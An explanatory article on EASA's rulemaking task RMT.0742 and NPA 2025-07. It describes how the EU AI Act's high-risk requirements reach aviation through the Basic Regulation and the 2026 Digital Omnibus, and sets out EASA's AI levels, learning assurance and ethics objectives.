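# Guillaume Soudain, EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742 and the EU AI Act

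## Guillaume Soudain and the task EASA set itself

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), based in Cologne, drafts the EU's civil aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft designs. RMT.0742 is its rulemaking task on "artificial intelligence trustworthiness". The agency is using the task to turn several years of non-binding guidance on machine learning into rules and standards for manufacturers, airlines, air traffic control providers and the authorities that oversee them. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the task, presents the work as a response to the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and specifically to its requirements for high-risk systems. Guillaume Soudain manages the AI programme that includes the task.

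### Why a system that learns does not fit

Aviation authorities approve safety-related software through a process called development assurance. The developer writes down what the system must do, breaks that into finer requirements, writes code for each one and tests the code against them. An assessor can then trace a piece of code back to the requirement it implements. Much of the confidence in the finished product comes from being able to trace code this way, since nobody can test a complex program in every situation it will meet.

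Machine learning breaks the chain between requirements and code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe functions "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". For example, a camera system might pick out the runway for a pilot on approach. A requirement can state at what distance and how reliably the system must do this, but no programmer writes code defining what a runway looks like. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match a set of labelled images. If the set has no snow-covered runways, the specification has a gap that reading the code will not reveal.

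EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) describes this as data management becoming a "proxy for requirements traceability". EASA holds that the established methods still work for stating the intended behaviour of the whole system and for putting a finished model into hardware and software. They fail at the design stage in between, where somebody has to show that the data are correct and cover the conditions in which the system will operate.

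It is also hard to predict how a network will respond to an input outside its training data, and a variation in the input too small for a person to notice can change the result. This is true even of a network with fixed weights, which is deterministic in that the same input always gives the same output. Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to predict. EASA called them incompatible with current certification processes and wanted to strongly limit their use in safety-related applications. For other systems, it set out to define "AI assurance", the evidence that an AI-based system performs its intended function safely within its declared operating conditions.

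### Soudain's role

Soudain's early slides on the subject give his job title as "Software Senior Expert / AI Project Manager". The title slide of *EASA AI Roadmap 1.0* (Soudain, 2020) is dated 1 February 2020, but the file name points to February 2021, so he held the post by early 2021 at the latest. He listed four cases on which EASA meant to test its first guidelines: runway detection with the company Daedalean, trajectory prediction with the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, the monitoring of trainee performance, and EASA's own estimate of fuel consumption.

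By spring 2024 Soudain was AI Programme Manager. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, his slide deck from that period, describes a programme of five core projects, each with its own manager: AI assurance, human factors, ethics, domain-specific work, and EASA's internal use of AI.

Soudain does not run the rulemaking task day to day. In its agenda for the August 2025 AI Days, the agency's annual AI conference, EASA (2025) listed him as Programme Manager for Artificial Intelligence and Giovanni Cima as Project Manager for RMT.0742. Soudain had the same title in the programme for Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a conference in Brussels on 30 June 2026, where his subject was the state of the roadmap and the priorities for rulemaking. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA's "rulemaking manager for AI" gave the update on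 RMT.0742 at the September 2026 AI Days. The article does not name the manager, so Cima's position is certain only for 2025.

The roadmaps, concept papers and terms of reference are agency texts and are not evidence of Soudain's personal opinions. His slides are a borderline case because he presented them under his own name, but mostly to explain agency policy.

### AI levels and human oversight

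EASA classifies AI applications by how much authority passes from the person to the machine. Level 1 AI, such as the runway detector, assists people by improving what they perceive (1A) or supporting their decisions (1B). Level 2 AI works with people and can make decisions automatically under their oversight. For example, a "virtual co-controller" could detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft alongside an air traffic controller. EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and a closer form, collaboration (2B).

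Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention. A person can still override the system at 3A but not at 3B, for which EASA gives the example of a drone that has lost its communication and control link. The amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on the level and on how critical the application is to safety and security.

On his 2024 slides, Soudain added a box after 3B for autonomous AI, with a question mark in it. He described it as future work, to be taken up only if such systems are considered acceptable as high-risk AI under Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight. EASA had similarly written in its 2023 roadmap that autonomous products may need a change to Article 14 first. It added that available technology did not match the adaptability, rationality and handling of uncertainty that autonomous flight would demand.

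### Trust, and the survey of aviation professionals

Soudain made his clearest public statement on trust in September 2025, in a press release from EASA (2025) on a survey of aviation professionals. He said that AI offers great opportunities for safety and efficiency, "but trust is critical". He took the survey as support for a balanced regulatory framework that gives citizens the highest level of safety and fosters innovation and competitiveness.

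EASA intends to use the survey's results in RMT.0742. The manager of the ethics project, Berlenga (2025), reported them in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, and Soudain was one of the report's three reviewers. EASA circulated the questionnaire among its AI community and through digital channels, kept it open for three weeks and closed it in January 2024 with 231 valid respondents. About 81% were men, 77.5% counted as senior, and 76% said they worked directly with AI-based systems. The respondents were self-selected and already familiar with the subject, and their answers were more than a year and a half old when EASA released them.

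Respondents read eight imagined situations and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance in each from 1 to 7. Across all eight, comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28. The press release calls the overall figure of 4.4 a rating of "acceptance", but it is the mean of all three. It is only slightly above 4, the middle of the scale, which stood for a neutral answer. In discussing one of the cases, Berlenga wrongly takes 3.5 as the middle, which would make the overall result look more favourable than it is.

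The differences between cases are more informative. An AI system that allocates airport terminals to airlines, the case least connected to safety, scored highest at 4.88. A system that monitors a pilot's body for signs of overload scored 4.18, near the bottom. The case assessed lowest was one in which AI takes over an air traffic controller's work and the controller's skills decay, with a comfort score of 3.62. In both low-scoring cases, a machine assesses or replaces a person's professional performance.

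Berlenga says two thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, but her own count of 171 out of 231 comes to 74%. Opinion on regulation was much firmer, with about 80% or more wanting rules in each of the six cases where EASA asked about it. For the monitoring of pilots, 215 out of 231 wanted rules. When a person and an AI system work as a team, 39% said the organisation that deploys the system should be accountable, and 6% said the human end user should be.

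Those answers support the part of Soudain's comment about safety and regulation. The part about competitiveness has little to do with what respondents rated, but it matches one of EASA's objectives in the 2023 roadmap, which is to support the leadership of European industry in AI.

### From the first roadmap to Concept Paper Issue 02

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first roadmap in February 2020. The first concept paper, with guidance for Level 1 machine learning, followed in December 2021. Concept papers are not binding, but EASA soon had a use for the guidance in real projects. In April 2022 it published its first special condition on machine learning, for general aviation. A special condition is an additional requirement that EASA sets when a product has a novel feature that the existing specifications do not cover. It lets a project go ahead,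 but EASA has to settle the requirements case by case.

The second roadmap, published in May 2023, extended the programme beyond machine learning to logic-based, statistical and hybrid techniques. EASA said this was partly because aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based systems. The roadmap also outlined the agency's rulemaking in some detail for the first time. It envisaged a common "Part-AI", with requirements for authorities, organisations and AI trustworthiness, followed by an analysis of what else each aviation domain needed.

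EASA had meanwhile put a draft of the second concept paper out for comment. Soudain reported 900 comments from 34 stakeholders, with industry the largest group at 49%. The final version, Issue 02, which EASA (2025) lists under 6 March 2024, refined the Level 1 guidance and added guidance for Level 2. EASA announced on its release that RMT.0742 would carry the guidance into generic rules and acceptable means of compliance. A proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to Level 3, came out in June 2026.

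A month after Issue 02, Soudain appeared with Rosemberg André da Silva of ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority, in a video on how an industry standard connects with rulemaking, part of EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2024). EUROCAE develops technical standards for aviation, and both men belonged to its AI working group. EASA can write a fairly general requirement and refer to an industry standard for the engineering detail, provided the standard exists. In October 2024 Soudain told a conference in Toulouse that the framework already allowed a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). The standard took longer, and at EUROCAE's symposium in April 2026 he sat on a panel titled "The first AI Standard is on its Way". EUROCAE (2026) recorded the panel's shared view that the document, ED-324, accommodates data-driven systems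 while keeping aviation's level of safety.

### The terms of reference

EASA gave RMT.0742 three objectives. One is to ensure that AI is trustworthy enough for safe use in aviation, in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The other two are to "enable the deployment" of AI, first in the domains covered by Article 108 of the Act, which links certain aviation rules to those requirements, and then in other domains such as aerodromes. The work has four subtasks, based on Concept Paper Issue 02:

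1. a proposal for an aviation framework on AI trustworthiness;
2. generic acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance material (GM) to go with it;
3. adaptations to the existing rules of the domains under Article 108;
4. adaptations to the existing rules of the other affected domains.

This keeps the two-step design of 2023, with common provisions first and domain-specific ones second, but drops the name "Part-AI" and leaves the legal form of the framework open. The agency drafts the texts itself with outside support, makes only a "light" impact assessment and consults the public. The dates are in the European Plan for Aviation Safety, EASA's regularly updated work plan.

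The list of regulations that EASA expects to see amended has 17 entries and reaches into nearly every part of civil aviation.

| Area | Regulations on the list |
|---|---|
| Aircraft design, production and maintenance | 748/2012, 1321/2014 |
| Air operations and crew | 965/2012, 1178/2011, rules for vertical take-off aircraft and air taxis |
| Drones and U-space (traffic services for drones) | 2019/945, 2019/947, 2024/1107, 2021/664 |
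| Air traffic management and controllers | 2017/373, 2015/340, 2023/1768, 2023/1769 |
| Aerodromes and ground handling | 139/2014, rules for safety-related aerodrome equipment, rules for ground handling |
| Information security | 2023/203 |

### How EASA makes rules

Under the Basic Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2018/1139), the EU law on civil aviation safety, the European Commission, not EASA, has the power to amend those regulations. EASA's part begins with a notice of proposed amendment (NPA), a published draft on which anyone may comment. EASA then reviews the comments, publishes its answers and revises the text. After that, the procedure can take either of two routes.

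EASA adopts specifications, AMC and GM by its own decision. These texts are not binding in the way a regulation is. A company that follows an AMC can count on the authority to accept its work as compliant with the rule, but it may use another method if it shows that the method achieves the same result. Certification specifications become binding for a particular product when EASA includes them in the basis on which it certifies the design.

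To change binding law, EASA sends the Commission an opinion with a draft. The Commission may alter the draft before adopting it as an implementing act or a delegated act. A committee of member state representatives votes on implementing acts, while the European Parliament and the Council can object to delegated acts. Companies usually get a transition period before the new rules apply.

RMT.0742 needs both routes because its terms of reference cover the regulations in the table and all the related specifications, AMC and GM. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. According to AVweb, EASA had still not responded to the comments in September, and a second proposal was to apply the general framework to the individual domains.

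## How the AI Act reaches aviation through aviation law

EASA presents RMT.0742 as a response to the AI Act, but the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, drones or air traffic control systems. Four provisions of the Act bring them into aviation through the Basic Regulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) changed several parts of this arrangement in July 2026.

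### From classification to a duty on the Commission

Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale or into use. Most aircraft meet the second condition because EASA has to certify their design.

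Section A of Annex I contains laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Section B contains laws on vehicles, marine equipment, railways and aviation, including the Basic Regulation. The entry for the Basic Regulation covers only the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment, so on a literal reading an AI system in an airliner is not high-risk under Article 6(1). Summaries tend to omit this limit and describe the annex as covering aviation in general, as William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* does.

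Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from most of the Act. Since July 2026, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to them in all cases. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test schemes known as regulatory sandboxes, also apply, but only in so far as the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. The earlier version kept Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112, the list that still appears in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It also kept Article 57, under the same condition as now.

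A drone manufacturer therefore has no duties under the high-risk requirements themselves. But the exemption does not cover every use of AI by an aviation company. If an airline uses AI to sort job applications, the system is high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, which covers employment, and the Act applies to it directly.

The last link is Article 108, which adds a provision to six articles of the Basic Regulation that each empower the Commission to adopt detailed aviation rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). When the Commission uses one of these powers for AI systems that are safety components, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This duty depends on the Act's definition of a safety component, not on the high-risk classification, so it extends to rules on airliners despite the narrow entry in Annex I.

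The requirements themselves are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act:

- **Article 8:** the system must comply with the requirements, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art.
- **Article 9:** the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10:** training, validation and test data must be relevant and representative, and the provider must check them for bias.
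- **Article 11:** the provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date.
- **Article 12:** the system must automatically log events while it operates.
- **Article 13:** the provider must give deployers the information they need to understand and use the system properly.
- **Article 14:** people must be able to oversee the system effectively, and to intervene or stop it.
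- **Article 15:** the system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack.

### What "taken into account" requires

The Commission has to consider these requirements when it drafts an aviation act on AI safety components, but it does not have to copy them. According to recital 44 of the Omnibus, it should base the act on the sector's technical and regulatory specificities, "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms". EASA and the national aviation authorities therefore continue to certify designs, approve organisations and enforce the rules. The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems built on general-purpose models, but exempts those related to Annex I products.

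Article 108 contains no test for how closely the aviation rules must match the Act. Article 12, for example, requires automatic logs. The Commission could write the same requirement into an aviation regulation, rely on existing rules for flight recorders, or decide that some systems need less logging.

Two recitals support a fairly strict reading of "taken into account". In recital 44, the lawmakers call the requirements "mandatory" and want them "fully covered" when the Commission adopts aviation acts. In recital 27, they expect Section B laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". However, recitals help interpret a law but do not create obligations, and the binding text uses only the phrase "taken into account".

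The duty also arises only when the Commission adopts an act, and Article 108 does not oblige the Commission to adopt any aviation rules on AI. The duty does not formally apply to EASA's specifications, AMC and GM, which are neither implementing nor delegated acts, but EASA is addressing the AI Act's requirements in them through RMT.0742.

### The domains added in July 2026

The six articles amended by the original Article 108 concern airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. From the start, EASA also planned to use RMT.0742 to amend the regulations on air operations, aircrew, air traffic controller licensing, aerodromes and ground handling, which were outside the duty created by Article 108.

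In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Basic Regulation to allow "a smooth integration" of the high-risk requirements. Parliament approved the negotiated text on 16 June 2026, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). The final regulation adds the duty to seven more articles, a change the lawmakers call a "technical correction". The table lists both groups of articles with their headings from EASA's edition of the Basic Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2023).

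| Domain | Original Article 108 | Added in July 2026 | Still without the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | 17 (implementing acts), 19 (delegated powers) | | |
| Aircrew | | 27 (training, testing, checking and medical assessment) | 23 (pilots and cabin crew), 28 (delegated powers) |
| Air operations | | 31 (implementing acts), 32 (delegated powers) | |
| Aerodromes | | 36 (aerodromes and their safety-related equipment), 39 (delegated powers) | |
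| Air traffic management and air navigation services | 43 (service providers, and organisations that design, produce or maintain systems), 47 (delegated powers) | | 44 (use of airspace and design of airspace structures) |
| Air traffic controllers | | 50 (controllers), 53 (training, testing, checking and medical assessment) | 54 (delegated powers) |
| Unmanned aircraft | 57 (implementing acts), 58 (delegated powers) | | |
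| Aircraft of third-country operators | | | 61 (delegated powers) |

The coverage is still incomplete. For instance, the article on air traffic controllers now includes the duty, but the parallel article on pilots and cabin crew does not, and the Omnibus contains no explanation for the difference. The gap may matter little in practice, since rules about who can hold a pilot's licence will seldom concern an AI component.

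The change makes one of EASA's distinctions in RMT.0742 out of date. The terms of reference place aerodromes among the domains outside Article 108. The Omnibus amended the Basic Regulation directly instead of changing Article 108, and aerodromes now come under the same duty as aircraft design.

### Which systems are safety components

The Omnibus also amended the definition on which the duty depends. A component of a product or of an AI system qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers property or people's health and safety. Under the amendment, a component fulfils a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce such risks. According to recital 7, the purpose that the provider sets is what counts.

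The new Article 6(1a) excludes from safety functions only systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience. Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless. Recital 7 is broader and excludes any system intended solely for such purposes. It could look like an exemption for EASA's Level 1 AI, which by definition assists people, but unlike Article 6(1a) it is not binding.

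Two invented products illustrate this. One is a landing aid in which a neural network finds the runway in a camera image and shows the pilot whether the aircraft is lined up with it. If the manufacturer presents the aid as a way to prevent runway accidents, it fulfils a safety function. If the manufacturer presents it only as a way to reduce workload, recital 7 suggests that it does not, and whether it is a safety component depends on what happens when it fails. In poor visibility, a network that places the runway 30 metres too far to the left could lead a pilot to land beside the runway. The aid is therefore a safety component under either description, unless other instruments would make such an error harmless.

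The other product is a maintenance-planning assistant for an airline. In its simple version, it assigns hangar space, staff and spare parts to tasks whose due dates come from the approved maintenance programme. Its purpose is efficiency. If a separate system tracks the due dates, a bad plan costs money but endangers nobody, so the assistant is not a safety component.

A more ambitious version predicts wear from sensor data and recommends when to inspect or replace parts. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts detecting worn safety-related parts as a safety function. Even if a vendor marketed the tool purely as a way to save money, a missed crack could leave a dangerous part in service. The Commission reasons similarly about software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if its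 failure could produce carbon monoxide.

A system can qualify in either way only if it is a "component". In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), a "product" is an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, and a "part" is an element of its type design. Planning software on an airline's office computers is neither a product nor a part. The Commission's draft accepts that an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk, but it also describes a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the regulated product.

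The difficulty is greater in some of the newly added domains. For example, an AI tool that helps an instructor grade a pilot's performance is hard to describe as an aircraft component. The lawmakers extended the duty to crew training rules without adapting the definition, so the duty may have less effect there than the list of articles suggests.

### The two dates, and testing before the rules arrive

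Articles 102 to 110 of the AI Act, including Article 108, have applied since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus brought them forward by only six days from the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. The European Commission had described the change as a clarification. The seven new provisions in the Basic Regulation took effect on the same day. Since then, the Commission has had to take the high-risk requirements into account in any relevant aviation act it adopts, but manufacturers and airlines have gained no new obligations.

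The high-risk rules for Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. Companies that make medical devices and other Section A products must comply from that date. The date has hardly any direct effect in aviation. A drone's collision-avoidance system may become "high-risk" in law then, but Article 2(2) still exempts it from Articles 8 to 15. The date is also not a deadline for the Commission or EASA to have equivalent aviation rules in place.

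Companies may be able to test their systems before then, because the new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products to check whether it conforms to Articles 8 to 15. A state must first adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must provide for governance, accountability and a high level of protection, and the company must agree a test plan with the competent authority. The Commission had originally proposed voluntary agreements between itself and interested states. Given the limited entry in Annex I, the article seems to cover drones but not airliners.

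It is less clear how these tests would fit with existing rules on test flights. Article 60a(6) requires testing to comply with the sector's own law. It then provides that that law's requirements do not affect the article's application "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A company might argue from the second sentence that a national framework can set aside an EU aviation rule, while an aviation authority would probably rely on the first.

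### Machinery has a deadline and aviation does not

The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so a factory robot now has the same kind of exemption as a drone. But the European Parliament and Council attached conditions to the move that are missing for aviation:

- The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.
- The acts must reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15, and also of Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.
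- They must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.
- They must apply by 2 August 2028.

Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. According to recital 42, the date is meant to avoid "a legal gap".

Neither Article 108 nor the seven new provisions set such a deadline for aviation. If the Commission has not adopted aviation rules on AI by August 2028, AI safety components in machinery will face binding AI-specific requirements, while those in aircraft may not.

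There are reasons for treating the two sectors differently. Machinery was about to come under the AI Act directly, so moving it to Section B without a deadline would have removed protection already set out in law. Aviation was in Section B from the beginning. EASA can also fall back on special conditions, although these bind only the applicant concerned, so other companies still have no general rule to design to.

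### The arguments over sectoral treatment

The lawmakers' main argument for sectoral rules is that two laws covering the same product "might lead to overlaps". They make this point about machinery in recital 42, and in recital 44 they justify aviation's treatment by its specific technical features and existing authorities. The overlap argument is strong in aviation because a component's safety depends on the rest of the aircraft. For example, the acceptable error rate of a runway detector depends on the pilot's other instruments and how the crew is trained to use them. A separate AI assessor with no authority over the instruments or training could not set the right error rate alone.

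The same regulation also supports the objection that sectoral treatment delays protection. In recital 37, the European Parliament and Council write that the high-risk requirements address risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and that they complement sector law without duplicating it. If existing product law does not fully cover those risks, part of the protection is missing until someone writes equivalent requirements for aviation. For machinery, the lawmakers considered the danger of a gap serious enough to set a date.

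Another objection is that protection could be weaker. The Commission must ensure that machinery rules reflect the AI Act's requirements, but for aviation rules it only has to take them into account. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, while the Basic Regulation's main objective is a high and uniform level of civil aviation safety.

Suppose a speech-recognition tool in a control centre misunderstands some accents more often than others. If the controllers catch every error, flights may remain safe, but the affected controllers have more work and may look slower than their colleagues. Article 10 requires developers to look for such bias, while a safety authority has less reason to. The objection about delay already has merit, because the Act's timetable for high-risk products sets no date for aviation. Whether protection will be weaker depends on how fully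 the Commission carries over requirements like Article 10, which cover more than safety.

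## What the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, would require

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal consists of detailed specifications (DS) on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The specifications are technical standards that set out what a developer has to achieve.

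### Why the specifications bind no one yet

Less than a week before publication, EASA told member states that it had cancelled "Part-AI", the set of common rules it had envisaged in 2023. EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) describe the specifications that replaced it as "a soft law approach". EASA wanted to link aviation to the AI Act while keeping some flexibility and relying on aviation's existing approval and oversight processes.

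Even after EASA adopts the specifications, manufacturers will have to follow them only if something binding refers to them, such as an amended regulation on drones or a special condition for one aircraft. Until EASA's second proposal leads to such references, companies can use the text voluntarily, as they already use the concept papers.

EASA expects the task to affect national authorities, holders of design and production approvals, and drone manufacturers, among others. The first users will mostly be companies that design AI-based systems, since EASA told the member states that its current focus was on design. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's aim as preparing for future requirements on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which are EASA's terms for Level 1 and Level 2 AI.

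### What the proposal covers and leaves out

The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. A supervised model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "crack" or "no crack". An unsupervised model finds patterns in unlabelled data, such as engine readings that differ from the rest.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, lists four exclusions under the clause on scope, DS.AI.010:

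- systems whose failure could be catastrophic;
- systems that keep learning while in use;
- hybrid AI with a high safety impact;
- AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check.

EASA has confirmed the first two in general terms. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, it said that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prevents continuous learning in safety-related systems. Developers may still improve a model, but they must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

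EASA has left several other techniques for later, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward; knowledge-based AI, which reasons from rules and facts that people have written down; and generative AI, such as large language models. It is less clear whether EASA has also deferred hybrid AI, which combines techniques. The third exclusion suggests that hybrids with little effect on safety might qualify, but 120magl lists hybrid AI among future challenges. EASA has begun work on some of these techniques in the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper.

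### How the demands grow with risk

The proposal keeps the AI level and the safety impact as EASA's two criteria for how much evidence is required. EASA told Halldale that the safety impact criterion works as it does for conventional systems, and that combining the two should let low-risk applications advance faster.

Under DS.AI.130, as 120magl describes it, the developer identifies what could go wrong and places each hazard in a class from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no safety effect. The developer also estimates how often the hazard will occur, from "frequent" to "extremely improbable". The result determines an assurance level between AL2 and AL6. 120magl gives the example of an automated taxiing system, which might be in class H3 and need AL3, with rigorous testing and a fallback procedure. The list has no AL1. If AL1 would be the strictest level, as the numbering suggests,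 its absence fits the exclusion of systems that could fail catastrophically.

"Extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion operating hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly that many hours. No developer can show such a rate by testing alone, so much of the evidence has to come from how the system was built and from other safeguards around it.

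### AI assurance from data to daily use

EASA's central method for the part of a system that learns is learning assurance, the planned and systematic work of showing that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements even on inputs it has not seen before. It serves the same purpose as tracing code back to requirements in ordinary software.

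The method comes from Concept Paper Issue 02, in which EASA names Guillaume Soudain as the author. One of the applications discussed there is a system that looks for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. Learning assurance for an X-ray version would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer defines the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the model has to work. Here these might include the material and thickness of the parts, the settings of the X-ray machine and the types of crack. As Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, explains, the ODD also guides the selection, collection and preparation of the data.
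2. The developer collects images that represent those conditions and has inspectors label the damage. The images used for training, validation and testing must be independent of each other, and the developer has to be able to trace where they came from.
3. The developer trains the model and looks for two opposite faults. A model that is too simple misses real cracks, while one that is too flexible memorises its training images and fails on new ones.
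4. The developer tests the model on images it has not seen, and checks how it reacts to small disturbances and to images from outside the ODD.
5. Once the system is in use, the organisation measures its performance against set indicators, looks for deviations and keeps records for investigators and authorities.

The hardest part may be showing that the data and tests cover the whole ODD. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA's concept paper asks for evidence that there are no safety gaps in the ODD. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of conditions into small blocks and check the data in each. Three parameters split into ten bands each produce 1,000 blocks, but ten parameters produce ten billion, far more than any collection of X-ray images could fill. The 2026 paper calls this a "significant engineering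 hurdle" and proposes a way to address it.

In Issue 02, EASA planned to complete its suggested means of compliance with the help of MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a project in the EU research programme Horizon Europe. MLEAP studied how to judge whether a data set is complete and representative, and whether a model is robust and generalises to new inputs. EASA (2026) still presented the project alongside the NPA in a paper for the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. MLEAP gives the assurance methods a research basis, but judging by the work on ODD coverage, they remain difficult to apply to systems with many parameters.

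*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) objects instead that neither EASA's proposal nor the planned industry standard ED-324 contains a structural test of whether the document that governs an AI system is complete. The paper argues this partly on the grounds that neural networks are not deterministic, which is wrong for a network with fixed weights, but the objection does not depend on that point. An assessor could check every item in a developer's file and still not know whether an important item is missing, and complete data would not solve this.

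### Human factors and explanations

The second part of the framework concerns the people who use the system. In Issue 02, EASA divides this part into explanations during operation, human-AI teaming, interface design, and the handling of errors and failures. 120magl places the corresponding requirements in DS.AI.170. The person and the system need a shared understanding of the situation and a way to redistribute tasks between them when it changes.

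Suppose an AI assistant advises an air traffic controller to turn one of two aircraft to the left. The controller has seconds to decide, so a full account of the network's calculations would be useless. The assistant helps more by showing which conflict the turn resolves and whether the traffic is within the conditions for which the developer tested it. The controller also needs to be able to reject the advice immediately.

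Engineers and accident investigators need other information, such as records of the inputs and of how the model behaved over time. EASA's concept paper treats this separately, as explainability for development and for use after operations. An assistant could give controllers clear advice but leave too few records for an investigator to find out why the advice was wrong.

### What happened to the ethics objectives

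Concept Paper Issue 02 contains eight ethics objectives, ET-01 to ET-08. A November 2025 slide in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows how EASA meant to rearrange them and connects them to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the AI Act. Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, presents the arrangement as a "guidance concept" and does not give the NPA's clause numbers, so the final wording may differ.

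| Objective in Issue 02 | Treatment on the slide |
|---|---|
| ET-01 Ethics-based assessment | Linked to an organisation's duty to keep assessing ethical aspects |
| ET-02 Human attachment | Kept, with overreliance moved to human factors |
| ET-03 Personal data privacy | Kept |
| ET-04 Avoidance of unfair bias | Kept |
| ET-05 Societal impact | Interaction with AI moved to explainability; another objective covers whether the planned use is acceptable |
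| ET-06 Environmental impact | Kept, as an analysis specific to AI |
| ET-07 Competency gap | Linked to an organisation's duty to adapt training |
| ET-08 Risk of de-skilling | Moved to human factors |

Most of the changes assign a concern to people who already have the means to deal with it. Human factors specialists, for example, are familiar with pilots who rely too much on an AI system and controllers who lose skills through lack of practice. On the slide, three of the objectives apply from Level 1 and three only from Level 2, so a simple assistant would face fewer ethics requirements than a system that makes decisions.

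### One requirement from the Act to the cockpit or control room

Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act requires developers to examine their data for possible bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Waller quotes the provision in full beside the ethics objectives.

EASA's framework makes reducing bias both an engineering task and an ethics task. In Issue 02, EASA treats it as part of making a data set correct, and the ethics objective ET-04 covers unfair bias. EASA mentioned both tasks when it described the NPA to Halldale, citing requirements for representative data and an emphasis on "managing bias, fairness, and ethical considerations".

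The developer of the speech-recognition tool that misunderstands some controllers' accents would include those accents in the operating conditions, check that the data represent each of them, and measure the errors for each separately. An average error rate of 2% could hide a rate of 8% for a group that accounts for a tenth of the speech. The last part of Article 10(2)(f) matters if the developer later retrains the tool on its own transcripts, because its mistakes with those accents would become training data. EASA does not allow learning during operation, so the developer can check for such errors before each update.

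A provider directly subject to the AI Act must examine its data for bias, but in aviation this examination is mandatory only if a binding text refers to the specification. Where bias causes extra work but no danger, an authority's case for requiring the examination will depend largely on whether the domain rule also makes the ethics provisions binding.

### A longer consultation, and no formal response yet

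EASA originally gave the public three months to comment, until 10 February 2026. On 12 January, Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) still told training organisations they had one month left. AVweb reports that the consultation closed in March but gives no reason for the later date. EASA probably announced the extension between 12 January and the original deadline.

As of September 2026, EASA has not issued its formal response, so its answers to criticism come from its meeting with member states just before publication and from statements to the press. Four national authorities raised concerns at or after that meeting, and EASA recorded those concerns with its replies.

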